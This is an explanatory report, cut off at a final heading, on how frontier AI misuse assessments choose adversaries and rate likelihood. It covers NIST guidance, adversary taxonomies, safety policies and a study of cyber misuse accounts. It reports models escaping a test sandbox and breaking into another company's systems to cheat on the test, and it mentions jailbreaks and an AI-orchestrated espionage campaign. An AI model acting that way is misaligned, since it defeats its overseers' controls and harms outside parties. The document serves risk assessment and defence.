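# How misuse risk assessments for frontier AI choose adversaries and rate likelihood

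## What a misuse risk assessment has to decide

A misuse risk assessment is a judgement about who might deliberately use an AI model to cause serious harm, how much the model would help them, and how likely they are to try. Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) do these assessments before a release and revise them afterwards. Most of the assessments' attention goes to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, because a single successful attack could do great damage.

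A misuse risk assessment informs the decision about how to release a model. On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and when a biology request trips a filter, a different model, Claude Opus 5, answers it.

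Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the second of its danger levels for biology, but the decision was hard because the model is good at helping with research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model. In a research exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would take 15 working days; the figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4. However, no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

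Those results don't settle whether to release the model, because the same advice helps some people more than others. A university virologist who asks why a culture keeps failing could probably get the answer from a colleague, so the model saves her some time. Someone with no training gets help that is hard to find elsewhere, but may have no laboratory to use it in. A state weapons programme already employs experts. Most people in any of these positions would never try to hurt anyone.

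*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and a person's or group's resources to a ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be. Everyone starts with some rungs, such as money, staff, materials or training. AI can add some of the missing rungs, but those still missing afterwards matter as much as those it added. The analogy is useful for comparing a novice with a state, but it leaves out whether either wants to cause the harm.

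Developers' own monitoring provides some evidence on that point. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported Anthropic's statement that it had shut down several possible efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. So some worrying requests come from people with training, though a request that resembles weapons research is still weak evidence that the person wants to use a weapon.

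Assuming the worst about every user also leads to blocking harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards it launched in June 2026 conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that two months later the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

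### Basic terms

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately misuse an AI model to cause harm. The word "deliberately" separates misuse from accidents, such as a careless researcher releasing something dangerous, and from misalignment, where the model itself behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

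The same capability can cause harm in more than one of these categories. CSIS describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. This was misalignment because nobody had asked for the break-in, but it would have been misuse if a criminal had directed the same skills at the same target. NIST leaves accidents out of its main guidelines, although in its appendix on chemical and biological risk it invites organisations to consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety training. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, accepted the narrow scope in its comments, CDT (2025), but stressed that developers still have to manage accidental harms.

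An *adversary* is a person, group or state that might deliberately use an AI model to cause harm. Many documents call this a "threat actor". A *threat model* describes which adversary could cause which harm, by what steps, and at which steps the AI model would help.

The model's abilities are easy to confuse with the adversary's, so this report uses a different word for each. *Capability* is what the model can do when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. *Capacity* is what the adversary can do or obtain without the model. *Intent* is the adversary's wish to cause a given harm. For example, a hospital microbiologist has capacity without intent, while an isolated extremist may have intent but almost no capacity.

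*Uplift* is how much having the model changes an adversary's chance of success or the damage done. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and other models already make possible. Suppose a small group attempting an attack has a 2% chance of success with textbooks and a search engine, 5% with the AI models already on the market, and 6% with a new one. The new model's uplift is four percentage points compared with having no AI, but its marginal risk is only one point because the group could already reach 5% with existing models.

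The risk from that one percentage point depends on how many groups try. If ten such groups make an attempt each year, the new model adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade. If no group tries, it adds none. The model could also increase the number of attempts by making a complicated process look manageable to people who would otherwise have given up on the idea. NIST counts such discouragement among the "motivational barriers" that a model might lower.

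*Likelihood* is the chance that a stated event happens in a stated period. Assessors need to name the event every time, because somebody is far more likely to ask a chatbot for help with a weapon than to build one and kill people with it. *Severity*, which NIST calls "impact", is how much harm follows if the event happens. NIST defines risk as a composite of the probability of a harm and its magnitude.

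*Safeguards* are measures that make misuse harder. They include training the model to refuse, filters like the ones on Fable, identity checks on users, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy). A *capability threshold* is a level of model capability that calls for specified safeguards. Anthropic's danger levels for biology are capability thresholds. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have led to the opposite decision.

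### The procedure in NIST AI 800-1

NIST's voluntary guidelines, AI 800-1, set out the whole process in order, mainly for the companies that first build a model. NIST starts from the position that misuse risks are "not a function of the model alone", since they also depend on adversaries' motives, resources and constraints, on how people build the model into products, and on society's defences. A harmful project is usually a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. Controls on physical materials can affect the outcome much more than the model does.

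Of the guidelines' seven objectives, Objective 1, "Identify potential misuse risk", concerns adversaries most directly. Developers should carry it out before they develop the model. NIST divides it into three practices.

Under NIST's Practice 1.1, developers anticipate a new model's capabilities by looking at "proxy models", which are models already in use that probably have similar abilities. They collect evidence on how useful the proxy models are for harmful tasks, how often people have misused them and how well their safeguards have worked. If the forecast is uncertain and the new model might need stronger protection, NIST suggests testing it more often during development.

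Practice 1.2 is to write threat profiles. Each one identifies the adversary or adversaries, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks where the model's capabilities matter, and the resulting harm. A threat profile is therefore a threat model in the sense given above, though its name suggests it describes only the adversary. For a model that gives good laboratory advice, one profile might concern a small untrained group and a known biological agent. The model could help the group with planning and troubleshooting but would not supply materials or facilities. A profile for a trained scientist would look different even if the agent were the same. NIST gives a cyber example in which a criminal organisation and a state might use the same ability to find software flaws in different ways, so each needs its own profile. Developers should also record how they selected their profiles and why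 they consider the coverage adequate.

Practice 1.3 is to estimate, for each profile, the likelihood of the harm and its impact. NIST allows both numbers and verbal ratings. Developers should:

- compare the model with the tools that adversaries already have, and assess only the marginal risk;
- consider adversaries' motives, willingness and capacity, and how many of them there may be;
- allow for existing barriers, such as limited access to physical materials, and for society's preparedness;
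- revise the estimate as evidence about real-world effects comes in, and where possible compare earlier predictions with what actually happened.

NIST's Practice 1.3 contains no scale for likelihood and no method for turning a judgement about motives into a probability, though NIST does refer readers to SP 800-30, its older general guide to risk assessment. In its chemical and biological appendix, NIST suggests dividing the work between developers, who understand what their model can do, and government agencies, which know more about adversaries and how likely attempts are. That seems sensible, but a developer working without government help then has to estimate likelihood, the part it knows least about. NIST also concedes that the historical record of chemical and biological attacks is too thin to give an easy baseline.

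The remaining objectives cover how the developer acts on the estimates. Under Objective 2, the developer plans which safeguards each anticipated capability would need, considering their costs and benefits and the organisation's risk tolerance. Objective 3 covers theft and insider threats. If a model's safety depends on keeping it confidential, NIST advises developing it only once the risk of unauthorised access is sufficiently low.

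Objective 4 covers measurement. Developers can begin with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and move to slower, more precise ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They should try hard to bring out the model's best performance, and account for any gap between their own effort and the effort an adversary could make. NIST also recommends red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards. The developer should compare the testers' expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant adversary, so the choice of adversary in Practice 1.2 also affects the testing. A safeguard that stops an amateur working for an afternoon may not stop a funded group working for six months. NIST acknowledges that developers often lack the means to imitate an adversary faithfully, and that doing so may be dangerous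 or unethical.

Under Objective 5, the developer estimates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and decides whether to release the model. If the risk is still too high, the options include delaying the release, adding safeguards and giving fewer people access. NIST advises leaving a margin of safety, which should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. Objective 6 covers monitoring for misuse and responding to it after release, and Objective 7 covers what to publish. The developer uses what it learns to update the profiles and estimates.

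### Status of the draft

AI 800-1 has never been finalized. NIST's US AI Safety Institute published the first draft in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, with comments open until 15 March 2025. NIST's announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes. Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, showed no further step as of December 2025. NIST's web page for such documents, *Guidelines* (2024), still listed a "Second Public Draft" in March 2026, and the latest items on NIST's AI news page on 5 December 2026 did not include a final version. None of these pages carries a notice of withdrawal.

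The old web page of the body that wrote the draft now describes its successor, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose work includes evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Two newer NIST drafts cover parts of the same ground. AI 800-2, from 2026, deals with automated benchmark tests, and SP 2400-801, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers evaluating "SI-driven uplift". Judging by their titles, neither seems to replace the full procedure. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News reported in September that it remained confidential. The 2025 draft is therefore still worth using as a description of the steps, though it has no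 official force.

NIST leaves two questions largely to the developer's judgement: which adversaries the assessment should consider, and whether likelihood should get its own score. Planning only for untrained individuals may miss the scientist who needs help with one difficult step, while planning for every state may block a lot of ordinary research to hinder programmes that hardly need the model. Practice 1.3 calls for an estimate of likelihood, but a capability threshold can trigger safeguards without one. If the developer of the laboratory model scores likelihood separately, a belief that few people will attempt an attack could justify lighter safeguards on a very capable model, so the decision would depend on how sound that belief is.

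## How an adversary is described

Before developers can choose which adversaries to plan for, they need a way to describe them. They can name a type, such as a lone actor, terrorist group, criminal gang or state, or they can rate the adversary on several attributes, such as training, money and time. Types are quick to write and easy to talk about, but two assessors who both write "terrorist group" may have very different groups in mind, such as four friends with a shared grievance or an organisation with a payroll. Rating attributes takes longer but makes such differences clear.

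### Named types

In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST separates states from everyone else. States often have several expert scientists, extensive resources and specialised facilities, and they may be pursuing national aims. Non-state adversaries usually lack some of these things and may have other motives. NIST offers three non-state profiles as illustrations:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities;
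- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD in a relevant branch of biology;
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

Some plausible adversaries fall between these profiles. An extremist cell of three people, one of them a microbiologist, is as small and poor as the adversary in NIST's last profile but has the training of the individual scientist. To handle such cases, NIST assesses every adversary on four dimensions: scientific expertise and laboratory experience, including tacit knowledge (practical know-how gained by doing the work); available time and other operational constraints; ability to get materials, through facilities, suppliers or money; and ability to get and use AI models, including by fine-tuning them, bypassing safeguards and stealing weights.

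NIST doesn't define levels on any of these dimensions, so each developer has to decide what "limited expertise" means. It says developers mainly need detailed profiles when a model may extend what malicious actors could do. For other models, a comparison with systems already in use is usually enough.

The research organisation RAND published a more exact scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, describe operations rather than the people behind them, so the same state might run many OC4 operations in a year and reserve OC5 for a few top priorities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies the levels to the theft of the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress.

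| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise in information security | several days | $1,000 | no infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in information security | several weeks | $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure |
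| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | several months | $1 million | major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, existing access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure and state help such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | $1 billion | state infrastructure developed over decades |

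RAND treats the titles only as examples, and the definitions override them. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it. RAND acknowledges that using one scale is a simplification, because funding, expertise, staff and access vary separately in real attackers. The simplification works quite well for RAND's purpose, because a company guarding its weights needs to know how much protection to buy. RAND asked security experts how feasible 38 attack methods would be at each level. Eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that expects only lower-level attackers can leave out the defences against those eight.

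RAND's scale is less useful for describing someone who wants to misuse a model. A person who asks a public chatbot for help with a weapon doesn't have to break into a company, as someone stealing weights does. A virologist with no hacking skills would be at the bottom of the scale, even though she would need less help with biology than almost anyone else. OC3 groups a ten-person crime syndicate with a disgruntled senior researcher, on the grounds that robust defences against either cost about the same. An evaluator measuring how much a model helps each of them would have little reason to group them.

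### Graded attributes

Cybersecurity analysts already record some of these factors separately. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format they use to exchange information about attackers, has separate fields for an attacker's type, role and sophistication (OASIS, *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01*, 2025). The sophistication scale has seven levels: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. "None" means a complete novice, and "strategic" means someone who can influence supply chains to introduce vulnerabilities. *Threat Actor Sophistication*, a page from the older STIX 2.0 text, separates skill from resources because an innovative attacker may have very little money, while an unskilled one may have the resources of an organised crime ring.

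Analysts mostly attach STIX labels to attackers they have already observed, but someone assessing an unreleased model has to describe people who haven't acted yet. James Zhang, then a master's student at Tsinghua University, designed a matrix for this purpose. He had found that developers' safety policies often use terms such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), he argues that evaluators should fill in a profile before they run a test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

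His matrix has six attributes with 29 tiers between them:

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | prompts a model through existing products | runs own copy of a model | builds tools and automated workflows around models | changes a model's weights | makes advances new to the field |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | none | knows the concepts, can follow protocols | has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | carries out and troubleshoots work independently | has intuitive mastery, innovates |
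| Organisational capacity (C) | one person or a cluster of up to 4 | about 4–12 people, informal leadership | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | publicly available resources | restricted or institutional access | own purpose-built facilities | large, sustained facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity (F) | under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | over $10 million |
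| Time horizon (T) | under 24 hours | 1 day–1 week | 1 week–1 month | 1–6 months | over 6 months |

"Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI models, while skill in biology, chemistry or hacking counts as domain knowledge. Infrastructure covers what the adversary can already use, and financial capacity covers what it could still buy. A complete profile has one tier from each row, so there are 12,500 possible profiles (5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5). Assessors who are unsure can give a range, such as T1–T3 for anyone with a month or less.

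Zhang drew the first four rows mainly from existing theories, such as models of how people acquire skills and how terrorist groups organise. He used records of past cases for money and time. Nearly all of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. He calls the top financial tier preliminary because he found few cases to base it on. The time tiers are also approximate. He based them on how long terrorists spent planning physical attacks and, for cyberattacks, on how long intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed, which leaves out their preparation.

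Assessors may also disagree about which tier fits. In one of Zhang's own examples, he puts a radicalised graduate researcher who has used AI only through consumer products at S2. His definitions reserve S2 for people who run their own copy of a model, so S1 fits better. His other example, a small criminal gang, gets I3, the tier for adversaries who own their infrastructure, although the gang rents its infrastructure. Zhang checked the matrix against published criteria for a good taxonomy, but he didn't test whether different people rate the same adversary the same way. Until someone does, a difference of one tier between two developers' profiles should be given little weight.

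### How a profile changes the test

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that gives good laboratory advice, and is worried about two adversaries. The first is an extremist cell of three people. One member has a doctorate in microbiology and works in a university laboratory. The cell has about $10,000 and is prepared to spend a year on its plan. Its members have used AI only through ordinary chatbots. The cell's profile is S1, P4, C1, I2, F2, T5.

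The other adversary is a group of twenty people with defined roles, $3 million, and its own premises and computers. Two members are engineers who can retrain an AI model. No one in the group has studied biology, and the leader wants a result within a month. The group's profile is S4, P1, C3, I3, F4, T3.

The group ranks far above the cell on RAND's scale because it has more people and money, but in biology the cell may well be closer to causing harm. Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction in its safety framework, in a passage Zhang quotes. According to Google DeepMind, the low- to medium-resourced actors likely to gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be a serious threat to the model's weights.

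A developer would need a different test for each adversary. The following designs apply advice from NIST and Zhang to the two invented cases:

| | Cell with a scientist | Wealthy group without one |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | people with doctoral training in biology, alone or with one or two untrained partners | people with no biology training who are good with AI, in a team with assigned roles |
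| Version of the model | a hosted version with its refusals in place, plus attempts to talk it past them | a retrained copy without refusals, connected to software tools |
| Task | the steps that a trained person would find hard | the whole plan, starting from nothing |
| Time | repeated sessions over many weeks | up to a month of continuous work |
| Number of tries | few at once, with time to learn from each failure | a large number of automated attempts in parallel |

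Participants' training has the most obvious effect on the result. If the evaluator tests the cell's profile on second-year undergraduates, the students may fail at routine steps that the microbiologist could do without help, and the model will look less useful than it is. Zhang suggests giving participants whatever the adversary would already know, so that the test measures how much the model helps with the remaining gaps. For the wealthy group, which lacks a scientist, the evaluator wants to know if the model can replace one, so participants should not be given a scientist's background knowledge.

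Time is harder to reproduce, since few evaluators can run a test for a year. NIST advises matching the adversary's time limits, and making the task smaller if the test has to be shorter. It also recommends that laboratory studies last long enough for several attempts at each task, because participants usually improve a lot after their first failures. A one-day test would miss most of that improvement, and the cell has a year to benefit from it. Participants also need time at the start to get used to the equipment and the model.

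The number of tries can change the conclusion even when the model stays the same. AI evaluators often report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If a model solves a difficult planning problem 3% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 14% in five tries (1 − 0.97⁵) and about 95% in a hundred (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Zhang asks which number of tries best matches the adversary's time and money. He cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when allowed to generate more text, so earlier tests with tighter limits had probably underestimated them.

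The wealthy group can afford a hundred tries, but it also has to recognise the right answer. In cyber work even a novice can often do this, because a program either gets into the target or it doesn't. In biology a wrong plan may look convincing to someone with no training, and the group could waste its month on one. The microbiologist might get more out of five answers than the group gets out of a hundred. An evaluator who counts the hundred tries as a success whenever one of them is correct would therefore overstate the risk from the group. It would be better to have the untrained participants choose which answer to use.

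A profile also describes the adversary at a single point in time. The group could use its $3 million to try to hire a scientist. Success would raise its domain knowledge from P1 to P4 and barely change the other rows. This is difficult with a one-month deadline, but a group with a year might manage it. To account for this, assessors could test a second version of the profile that includes the scientist.

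### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix has no row for how the adversary gets access to the model. This matters little for the models Zhang is most concerned about, those with openly released weights that anyone can download. It matters a great deal for a closed model, because the group's engineers know how to retrain a model but can't use that skill to remove its refusals unless they can steal the weights or the developer offers retraining as a service.

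The matrix also has no row for intent. Zhang describes his graduate researcher as ideologically committed and his gang as wanting money, but neither fact affects the codes he gives them. The time row assumes a harmful aim, since it measures how long the adversary pursues one, but it doesn't record how much the adversary wants to succeed or what might deter them. Without that assumption, the cell's profile would also fit many harmless people, such as a microbiologist starting a business with two friends, $10,000 and a year to spare. A complete profile doesn't show how likely an attempt is or how many such groups exist, so an assessor who uses the matrix has to get that information, which NIST's Practice 1.3 calls for, from another source.

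### Skill and risk in Anthropic's banned accounts

Many descriptions of adversaries rank them by skill, on the assumption that more skilled attackers are more dangerous. Anthropic's records of banned users provide a rough check on this assumption for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found, and that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from a larger set of accounts banned in that period because they knew enough about what the users had done to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

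The team then gave each account a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts:

- threat, up to 35 points, for clear malicious intent, technical skill, intelligence about the user and attempts to avoid detection;
- vulnerability, up to 35 points, for how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface was;
- impact, up to 30 points, for actual or potential consequences.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, graded technical skill from the user's prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues added the parts of the score together because multiplying them would give zero whenever one part was zero, so someone who had written working malware but not yet used it would count as no risk. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is, and the team says it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

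Skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the other components. The number of techniques a user tried was a similarly poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The choice of interface made no clear difference either.

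What users did with the model was more informative. Most wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used it to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between systems inside a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement distinguished high-risk users better than any other technique. The scoring system may partly explain this result, because it gives lateral movement and similar activities some of its heaviest weights.

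Guru and colleagues conclude that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones mainly in orchestration, which means getting a model to carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human input. Their main evidence is a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The attackers built software around Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so that it could explore networks, steal credentials and decide what to try next. People set the strategy and controlled the final removal of data. The campaign got the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did.

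This case is good evidence against ranking attackers by the number of techniques they use. It is weaker evidence that orchestration separates high-risk from low-risk users in general, because the team didn't measure orchestration across the 832 accounts or compare its correlation with risk to that of skill. Assessors using the older method of sorting adversaries by type would also have identified this one correctly, since most would rate a state-sponsored espionage group as high-risk.

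The low correlation for skill may be partly due to how the team chose and rated the accounts. The study includes only people whom Anthropic caught, and very skilled attackers may be better at avoiding detection or may not use Claude at all. If most of the remaining users have similar skills, the correlation will be lower than among attackers in general. Grading skill from prompts is also unreliable, since an expert in a hurry may write the same short request as a novice, and that would lower the correlation further. All the accounts were used for cyber misuse, where the model can carry out much of the attack itself. In biology someone still has to do the laboratory work, so training probably matters more there.

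Even with these limits, the study gives reason not to assume that unskilled cyber attackers are low risk. More of the low- and mid-skill users were using the model in live operations in the second half of the year than in the first. In September 2026, CyberScoop reported on a newer Anthropic threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026. In it, the company concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. That conclusion is broad for one based on cases a single company detected, but it is consistent with the study's findings.

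Zhang's matrix can accommodate much of this because it separates hacking knowledge from skill with AI. His S3 tier includes orchestrating multi-step workflows, so a user with little hacking knowledge could be P2 but S3, and an evaluator should then test the model with automated workflows already built. But these workflows are getting easier to obtain, and once an attacker can download one that works, S1 users will be able to do what now takes S3 skills. A developer should therefore record what software it assumed each adversary could get, and recheck that assumption before the next release.

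## Which adversaries developers plan for, and why

Developers describe the adversaries they plan for in their frontier safety policies, where they commit to safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. On 21 April 2026, Zhang surveyed the policies of the twelve developers that had published one and copied out every description of an adversary he found. The table covers seven of them. The Anthropic row follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The other rows give the wording in force at the time of the survey.

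| Developer and date of policy | Biological or chemical harm | Cyber harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "novices" with a basic relevant technical background; also experts, non-state actors and terrorists | "unilateral actors" and professional hackers, but no adversary in the High threshold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds; well-resourced teams that lack a leading specialist | none |
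| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | actors with low to medium resources | well-resourced state actors |
| Meta, April 2026 | small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | none, but compares the model with expert teams working for a month or more |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | people with medium skill, such as a science or engineering education; experts with a relevant PhD | people with low or medium skill; well-resourced experts |
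| Amazon, February 2025 | people who aren't experts in the subject | people with moderate skill, such as an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Nvidia, February 2025 | none | none |

Cohere and NAVER, two smaller developers, also named no adversary. The start-up Magic gave the most specific description, of a malicious person with three months, $1 million worth of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Most of the other descriptions are broad. Amazon's "non-expert", for example, could be a chemistry graduate or someone who last studied science at school.

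The OpenAI row may soon be out of date, because the company was rewriting its policy in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In September, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to judge a new model, Astra.

For biology and chemistry, the policies that name an adversary start with people of little or moderate skill, and several add a more expert one. The policies agree less about cyber harm. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber misuse, although the company lists offensive cyber operations as a priority in a separate document on legal compliance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level for cyber if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, according to the text quoted in the commentary *OpenAI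 rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

Neither description mentions who is using the model. That makes some sense, because the user's skill matters less when the model carries out most of the attack, but designers still need to know who will try to get past the safeguards.

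The policies also differ in which tools they assume the adversary already has. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools of 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its more demanding threshold. NIST advises comparing a new model with whatever adversaries can use now. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the model before it. After ten releases the chance has risen by ten points, but an assessor who always compares with the previous model never sees a rise of more than one. An assessor who uses a fixed baseline measures the full ten-point rise, but may attribute to the newest model a danger that older ones already pose.

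### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the first threshold if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science or engineering degrees, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't define "significantly", so whoever reads the test results has to judge how much help is enough.

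Once a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic thinks its developer should be able to make a strong argument that individual users and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic's own measures include filters, vetting for users who need exemptions, payments to people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. It expects to meet the standard continuously but says it can't guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

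The threshold for novel weapons concerns a stronger adversary. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a new weapon, where the team would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Anthropic's footnotes make this more precise:

- the small number might be in the hundreds;
- the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes;
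- "otherwise" means in a world with only the AI models of 2023;
- the weapon could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Anthropic has revised its description of this adversary more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Zhang records that by April 2026 the example had become "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The present wording dates from 26 May 2026, and the July revision did not change it. Anthropic explained in its changelog that it wanted to "better track the threat model of concern", and said in a footnote that it is focusing on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".

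The April wording described a team with moderate resources and expert backing. In the May wording, the team still has money and scientists, but the test is now whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist the team lacks. This is narrower than asking whether the model helps the team. Almost any good model helps trained scientists in some way, so that question doesn't separate dangerous models from merely useful ones. A large time saving is also no longer enough by itself. For example, the time that teams saved in the bacteriophage exercise with Mythos 5.2 doesn't show that they would otherwise have needed such a specialist.

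The scarcity of specialists is currently a safeguard. A team that wants one has to find someone willing, and anyone it approaches might report it. A model that could do the specialist's part would remove that risk and also save the team a salary.

The new threshold is still difficult to test, because evaluators must work out what the specialist would contribute that several recent PhDs couldn't. The policy also gives no examples of real groups that resemble the team in the footnote, so outsiders can't easily check whether such a team is realistic or only plausible.

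### Reasons for choosing an adversary

None of the quoted passages amounts to a set of rules for choosing adversaries, but the reasons that developers give suggest five questions they ask:

- Who would gain most from the model?
- Which kind of adversary is most numerous?
- Who could do the most damage?
- Who has an access route?
- Whom could the safeguards stop?

Anthropic relied on two of these in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard at the time didn't need to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that the danger from known weapons came from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model, so leaving them out made little difference to the risk.

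In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because the expected harm would be substantial even if few people tried to use them. It ranked chemical weapons lower, reasoning that an attacker would need many smaller attacks to reach the same scale and that the authorities might detect the early ones. It left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the analysis for now because access to materials limits attackers more than lack of knowledge does.

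These considerations often favour different adversaries. Suppose that over ten years 50 untrained groups attempt a biological attack, and a new model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. In the same period two well-funded teams with trained scientists also try, and the model raises their chance from 10% to 15%. An untrained group that succeeds kills 100 people, while a successful team kills 10,000. With these invented figures, the model has the following effects:

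| | Untrained groups | Well-funded teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success multiplied by | 5 | 1.5 |
| Increase in percentage points | 0.4 | 5 |
| Extra successful attacks | 50 × 0.004 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 |
| Extra deaths | 20 | 1,000 |

A developer would start with the untrained groups to prevent as many attacks as possible, but with the teams to prevent deaths. The model raises the untrained groups' chances by a larger factor, but the teams' chances by more percentage points, so developers who write that novices gain most should say which comparison they mean.

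Asking which adversaries the safeguards can stop helps a developer decide where to focus effort, but it can distort an estimate of risk. If the developer leaves out every adversary that its filters can't stop, the remaining risk will look low however dangerous the model is. It would be better to keep those adversaries in the estimate and state that no planned safeguard would stop them.

### Planning around novices

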